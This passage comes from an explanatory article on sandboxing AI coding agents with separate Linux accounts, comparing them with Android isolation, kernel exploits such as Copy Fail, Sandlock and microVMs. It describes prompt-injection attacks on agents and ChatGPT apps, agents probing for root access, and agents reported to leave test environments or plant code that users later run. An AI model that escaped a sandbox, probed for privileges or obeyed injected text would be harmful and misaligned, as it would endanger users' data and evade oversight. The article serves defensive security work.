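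This program is in the agent's own home directory, where the agent could replace it, which is presumably why the tool checks it against a stored fingerprint before each run.

Some developers do the same thing by hand. Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) describes a developer whose own account holds cloud keys, customers' configuration files, a signed-in browser and the right to run commands as root. He gave Claude Code a separate account with none of these. It uses a restricted database user and has to ask him when something needs root. This lets him avoid approving each command, which he finds too tedious.

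joshtronic's *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* gives similar reasons. The developer also reports that he has repeatedly watched the agent check whether it could run commands as root without a password.

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, lets several AI agents share one virtual machine, each with its own Linux user and private home directory, according to its *Run isolated AI agents in one sandbox*. A researcher agent and a programmer agent, for example, can exchange files through a shared folder while keeping the rest of their work private from each other. The customer's application can still read every agent's files.

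Vercel accepts only user names made up of lower-case letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. This prevents command injection, the kind of flaw that let attackers choose a process's user ID through Zygote. Vercel also warns in its documentation that when an application removes an agent from a group, processes the agent has already started keep their group access until they exit.

### An agent's account on Alice's computer

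Suppose Alice, whose user ID is 1001, creates an account with user ID 1003 for her coding agent. She shares one project folder with the agent and closes her home directory to other users.

| What the agent's commands try to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Alice's diary, browser cookies or cloud keys | Refused | The files belong to 1001, and her home directory is closed |
| Replace an installed system program | Refused | The program belongs to root |
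| Change the shared project | Allowed | Alice granted access |
| Read system settings and the list of accounts | Allowed | Linux leaves many files readable by everybody |
| See which programs Alice is running | Usually allowed | Linux shows other users' processes by default |
| Send data to any website | Allowed | An ordinary account has no network limits |
| Make any system call open to ordinary users | Allowed | Nothing filters the calls |
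| Use the keys stored in its own account | Allowed | The agent needs them for its work |

The first row holds only if Alice's home directory is closed, and some Linux systems leave it open by default. The process list can also expose passwords, because it shows the full command that started each program, and people sometimes type passwords into commands.

The agent needs some network access to reach its language model, and usually to download packages. Linux's firewall can recognize traffic by user ID, so the tool's documentation explains how to send web traffic from the agent's account through a filter that Alice controls and block almost everything else. Without this setup, the agent can also reach other devices on Alice's home network and any test server running on her computer.

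Illuminated Computing describes a way to limit what an agent can do with its own keys. The agent has a key for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, but the key is password-protected, and the developer uploads the agent's work himself. He worries that an agent could record his typing to learn the password. Running the agent in a separate account can't rule this out, because he works in command lines that run under the agent's user ID, and the kernel treats everything in that account as one user.

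The agent can also escape the sandbox without exploiting a vulnerability. It can change the project's code, which Alice will probably run from her own account to see whether it works. Anything the agent has added then runs as user 1001 and can read her diary. The tool's documentation describes the same danger for shared programs, which a malicious agent could modify and then wait for the user to run. On Android, the signature check on updates stops one app from altering another's code. Alice can avoid the problem by running the project only in the agent's account or by reading the changes first.

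### What the account lacks

Android began with little more than a separate user ID for each app, and its engineers spent years adding other layers. One of them, SELinux, uses the user ID. Unplugged's *untrusted app all*, a copy of part of Google's policy, states that Android assigns the standard SELinux label for untrusted apps to any app whose ID falls between 10000 and 99000, unless the app's signature gives it a different one. Many ordinary Linux systems don't use SELinux, and those that do usually place few limits on people who log in, so creating user 1003 doesn't bring such a policy with it.

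The tool changes the groups and user ID, two of the steps Zygote takes before it runs an app's code. It doesn't apply an SELinux label or hide other users' folders. It also doesn't install a seccomp filter, so the agent's processes can make system calls that Android would block.

Android also limits what an app can do with its own files. Android's *app neverallows*, a file listing what its SELinux policy must never permit, bars apps built for Android 10 or later from running program files stored in their own private directories. An attacker who gets an app to save a file therefore can't run it directly. A coding agent needs to run files it has saved, because its work consists largely of writing and running programs.

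The last difference is in how services identify the caller. Some Linux services can check the caller's user ID, as Android's location service does. The database Postgres, for example, can recognize which Linux user is connecting. But most of what an agent uses is on the internet, where a service such as GitHub checks only a key or token and gives the same access to anyone who presents it. If a web page tricks the agent into sending its token to a stranger, the stranger can use it from another computer, where the limits on user ID 1003 don't apply. An Android app can leak data it has already read, but it can't give away its location permission this way.

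### Copy Fail

In April 2026 a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail tested how much these missing layers matter. The security company Theori had found that a logic error in the kernel's encryption code let an ordinary user change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file the user was only allowed to read. By changing a program that runs as root, the user could become root. Dirty COW had a similar effect, but exploiting it required winning a race condition, which Copy Fail doesn't require.

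Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the discoverers' own page, reports that one short script worked unmodified on four widely used Linux systems, and that an attacker needed only an ordinary local account. Both Theori and CERT/CC date the flaw to 2017, but sources differ on the first affected version. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) gives Linux 4.17, while James's mailing-list message in *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) gives 4.14, which is more likely because it came out in 2017.

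According to UCLA's *linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026), Theori reported the flaw on March 23, and Linux's developers fixed it on April 1. Theori made it public on April 29, and reports of attacks followed within a day. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) records that the flaw was in the US catalog of exploited vulnerabilities by May 1.

Alice's separate account would have failed this test until she installed the update, because any program running as user 1003 could have become root and read her diary. Xint Code rates the danger as high for shared machines and for services that run customers' code, including agent sandboxes. It rates single-user laptops lower because their owner is the only user. Once Alice gives an agent its own account, her laptop has a second user whom she doesn't fully trust, so the higher rating fits it better.

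An Android app couldn't have reached the flaw in this way. To use the faulty code, a program must first open a particular type of socket. The policy file that limits running programs lists socket types that untrusted apps must never use. This type was already on the list in Android 10, years before anyone reported Copy Fail, and it is still there in Android 16. Both Google's part of the policy and the phone maker's part must follow the list.

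This evidence comes from the policy, not from running the exploit on a phone. The rule also covers only untrusted apps, so an attacker who had already taken over a more privileged process might have been able to use the socket. But the rule denies the socket to ordinary apps, even on a phone whose kernel contains the bug. Android's engineers didn't need to foresee Copy Fail, because they had already denied apps a long list of rarely used socket types, one of which turned out to lead to a serious bug.

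Administrators of ordinary Linux machines had to add a similar rule after the disclosure. Feistel Party's *Deny alg_socket to Containers with SELinux to Mitigate CVE‑2026‑31431* (2026), published two days later, shows how to do this for containers, which are packaged programs that run with a restricted view of the machine. Most applications, it notes, never use this type of socket. etbe's *Copy Fail on Debian and SE Linux* (2026) examines which programs the SELinux policy allowed to open the socket on a computer running Debian, a common version of Linux. One was the program that manages network connections. SELinux can therefore make the same distinction on other systems, but someone has to write the rule and apply it to the agent.

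A second flaw from 2026, known as Bad Epoll, shows the limits of this defense. It is a use-after-free in the part of the kernel that lets a program wait for events from many sources at once. Android apps depend on that feature, so Google can't block them from using it.

*'Bad Epoll' vulnerability allows root access on Linux and Android* (SC Media, 2026) describes a researcher's exploit that worked even from inside Chrome's sandbox for web pages, although an attacker had to act within a window of only six processor instructions. The flaw affects Linux 6.4 and later. *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that Google paid the researchers $92,337 for showing that an ordinary user could become root. SC Media's headline overstates its evidence, which is only that the flaw could affect Android. Neither article describes a successful attack on a phone.

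### Other ways to confine an agent

Alice can add some of the missing layers without changing the whole system. Linux's Landlock feature lets a program restrict itself, and any program it starts, to chosen files and network ports. The kernel enforces these restrictions, and setting them doesn't require root. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock with seccomp filters in a tool for running agents' commands.

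Sandlock has the kernel enforce fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read. When a decision depends on what the command does while it runs, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. For example, if a command tries to connect to a website, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. The command can't swap the address after the check, which avoids the time-of-check problem that made process IDs unsafe on Android.

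The supervisor can also limit which pages of a site a command may reach, but for encrypted traffic the command must first trust a certificate that Sandlock supplies. Changes to files can go to a temporary copy, so Alice can review them before accepting or discarding them. Her review helps when the changes include code she intends to run herself.

Wang and Zheng report that Sandlock behaved as its rules required in all ten of their checks. The checks covered cases such as trying to read a forbidden folder, so they show that the rules work but are little evidence of how well the tool would resist an inventive attacker. Sandlock relies on the computer's kernel, and its designers exclude kernel vulnerabilities from what it protects against.

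Several other methods are in common use. Namespaces give a process its own view of files, other processes and the network, and tools such as bubblewrap use them to build sandboxes. Containers combine namespaces with other limits. Google's gVisor runs a second kernel, as an ordinary program, between the sandboxed code and the real kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly, and Amazon's Firecracker is a program for running them.

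| Method | What separates the agent from the computer | Start-up time in Wang and Zheng's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Linux user | User ID, enforced by the shared kernel | Not included |
| Sandlock | Landlock, seccomp and a supervisor, on the shared kernel | About 6 milliseconds |
| bubblewrap or firejail | Namespaces and seccomp, on the shared kernel | About 30 milliseconds |
| Firecracker | A separate kernel in a microVM | About 100 milliseconds |
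| gVisor | A second kernel that handles system calls | About 200 milliseconds |
| Docker containers without root | Namespaces and seccomp, on the shared kernel | About 300 milliseconds |

In Wang and Zheng's experiments, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, and ordinary Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock. These times are rough. Wang and Zheng tested their own tool on a single inexpensive computer and compared it only with Docker and with no sandbox.

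An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and if 30 commands each wait 300 milliseconds for a new sandbox, the delays add up to nine seconds. But Alice could start one container or microVM in the morning and run every command inside it, so she would wait only once. Sandlock's speed therefore matters most to someone who wants a fresh sandbox, with different limits, for each command.

More importantly, containers and separate accounts both use the computer's own kernel, so Copy Fail affected both. In a microVM, the same exploit would give the agent root only inside the virtual machine, and the attacker would still need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to get out. Wang and Zheng themselves write that for hostile code from many customers a microVM "remains the right answer". Vercel uses both separate accounts and virtual machines. An unpatched kernel flaw in its virtual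 machine could let one agent read another agent's files, but wouldn't by itself let the agent reach a different customer's machine.

Shared folders are still a problem with a microVM. The Illuminated Computing developer notes that Vagrant, a tool for setting up virtual machines, lets the virtual machine edit the file that controls its setup. An agent inside could change that file and wait for him to run Vagrant again. He likes the separate account because everything runs on one computer and he had to set it up only once, though he isn't sure whether a virtual machine would be more secure. He is mainly frustrated that the agent can't run Docker containers, because the usual way of allowing this would nearly give it root access.

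The companies that make coding agents have mostly chosen sandboxing tools that work on the user's existing kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a study of agent sandboxes for Macs, lists the built-in sandboxes of Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok Build among those that rely on the operating system or on a programming language's runtime. E2B and Vercel, which run agents on their own servers, use microVMs. The difference makes sense because a hosting company has to protect its customers from one another, while a coding agent has to start easily on somebody's laptop.

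In Prasakis's survey, fewer than 40 percent of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited them through his own contacts and university groups, calls the results anecdotal, and was developing a competing sandbox. Even so, people probably won't use a protection they find awkward to install, and Android users don't have to install the sandbox.

### How far Android's experience applies

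The best reason to copy Android is that the kernel enforces its limits no matter what the model has been persuaded to do. Many agents rely instead on written instructions telling the model which files to leave alone. Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents that manage people's files, messages and other accounts. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming messages, so an attacker who took control of the message-handling code could bypass the file access controls.

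The researchers devised 16 attacks and tried them on the agents in their recommended configurations, skipping a few that didn't apply to a particular agent. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, the most popular agent. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container, stopped four of the five attacks aimed at its sandbox, such as stealing stored credentials. When the researchers repeated the tests on one agent with two other language models, most of the attacks still worked. This is good evidence that the weaknesses lay in the software around the model, where ordinary security engineering can fix them.

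Separate accounts also take up little disk space, and administrators have managed them for decades. The commands that limit a person's access limit an agent's too. If a developer would otherwise give the agent access to everything, a separate account removes the easiest ways for it to cause harm. An agent that deletes the wrong folder or looks for cloud keys can reach only what is in its own account.

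Android's isolation doesn't depend on knowing an app's code in advance, so file permissions would also apply to the new code an agent writes as it works. New code is harder to check for malware, though. An app's code is fixed when the developer signs it, so Google can scan it before millions of people install it, and researchers who find malware on one phone can look for it on others. An agent's script may exist on one computer for only a few seconds. This difference matters more for bugs that file permissions can't protect against.

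The agent might find such bugs itself. The researcher who discovered Copy Fail used an AI tool for analyzing source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. The headline of TechRadar's *"Copy Fail" flaw impacts all Linux kernels released since 2017* puts the scanning time at about an hour, which doesn't include the researcher's own preparation and checking. In the same article, David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd says he thinks the cost of finding flaws like this may have fallen by about a factor of ten, though his company's business is finding vulnerabilities.

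AI tools appear to find some serious kernel bugs and miss others. SC Media reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a flaw related to Bad Epoll in the same part of the kernel but missed Bad Epoll itself, which a researcher then found by hand.

An agent could use a published exploit without finding the flaw itself. A working script for Copy Fail was on the internet from the end of April 2026, and an agent running under a separate account can normally download files. An attacker could have used prompt injection to get an agent to download and run the script. Android malware has also used public exploits, but its makers had to build an app and persuade people to install it, whereas prompt injection requires only text that the agent will read.

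There are signs that agents test their limits without an attacker's help. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that agents had left their test environments. The developer who saw an agent check for root access describes a much milder case. The Illuminated Computing developer says he doesn't trust an AI to understand that exploiting vulnerabilities is unacceptable, and that he now installs updates by hand more often. That is sensible if only one kernel separates the agent from everything else on the machine.

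These objections mainly concern the strength of the sandbox, which Alice can improve with filters, timely updates or a separate kernel. Credentials are harder to deal with because the agent needs them to do useful work. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, two attacks worked against all four agents, including those with sandboxes. One obtained another user's data through the agent, and the other made the agent send messages to people it shouldn't have contacted. The agents already had the necessary access, so the attackers didn't need to break out of a sandbox.

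### Agents that work across apps and accounts

On Alice's phone, separate user IDs keep the hotel app and the calendar app apart. If she asks one AI agent to book a hotel and put the dates in her calendar, the agent needs access to both apps. That makes it a potential confused deputy, like the contacts app that leaked her address book.

ChatGPT's app store is a real example. Since late 2025, OpenAI has let people use other companies' apps inside ChatGPT conversations. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, counted 122 apps in December 2025 and 888 by May 2026. The apps run on their developers' servers, and one app can't call another's functions directly. But the language model can call all of them, and it reads the whole conversation, including Alice's requests and whatever each app has returned, as a single text called its context.

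The researchers built a malicious app that used this to influence another one:

1. The user connects the malicious app, which appears to offer something useful, and a genuine hotel app.
2. The malicious app adds text to the conversation saying that hotel searches should use Osaka instead of Tokyo.
3. Later the user asks for a hotel in Tokyo.
4. The model reads the earlier text as an instruction and asks the hotel app for rooms in Osaka.

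The hotel app received an ordinary request from ChatGPT and answered it correctly. In another version, the model used the second app without any request from the user. All six ChatGPT models the researchers tested followed the injected instructions. The researchers also found that an app could hide its message from the user and give it priority over the user's own requests. They saw no sign that any published app from another company was doing this, so the study shows that such attacks are possible but not that they have harmed anyone. The researchers had reported that route to OpenAI, which hadn't closed it when they wrote.

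Wang and colleagues propose giving each app its own isolated context, which they compare to Android's separate user IDs. The main conversation would pass an app only the information it needed, then check the answer before using it. They explain that this would be weaker than Binder. The kernel can attach the sender's user ID to a Binder message and deliver it without interpreting its contents, so the contents can't change how the kernel behaves. But a language model has to read an app's answer to check it, which leaves the check open to prompt injection, because text in the answer may change what the model does next.

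An agent that operates Alice's phone by reading the screen and tapping for her would have the same weakness. A stranger's text message, a product review or a notification would reach the model along with the buttons it needs to press. If the model took a sentence in the text message as an instruction, it could open the banking app and start a payment. The banking app would receive taps made with Alice's authority, much as it does when a banking trojan uses the accessibility service. The apps would still have separate user IDs, but the agent would carry information and instructions between the apps.

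Separate accounts can help if Alice also divides the work. Sandlock can run a task in stages, each with its own limits, so that the stage that reads web pages can't access private files and the stage that handles private files can't reach the internet. The kernel enforces these limits even if a malicious web page has taken over the first stage. But Wang and Zheng point out that the first stage can still pass misleading text to the second. A program between them could accept only a date, a price and a hotel name from a fixed list, which would greatly limit what an attacker could pass on. That works for booking a hotel, but not for an agent that Alice has asked to read her email and decide what to do.
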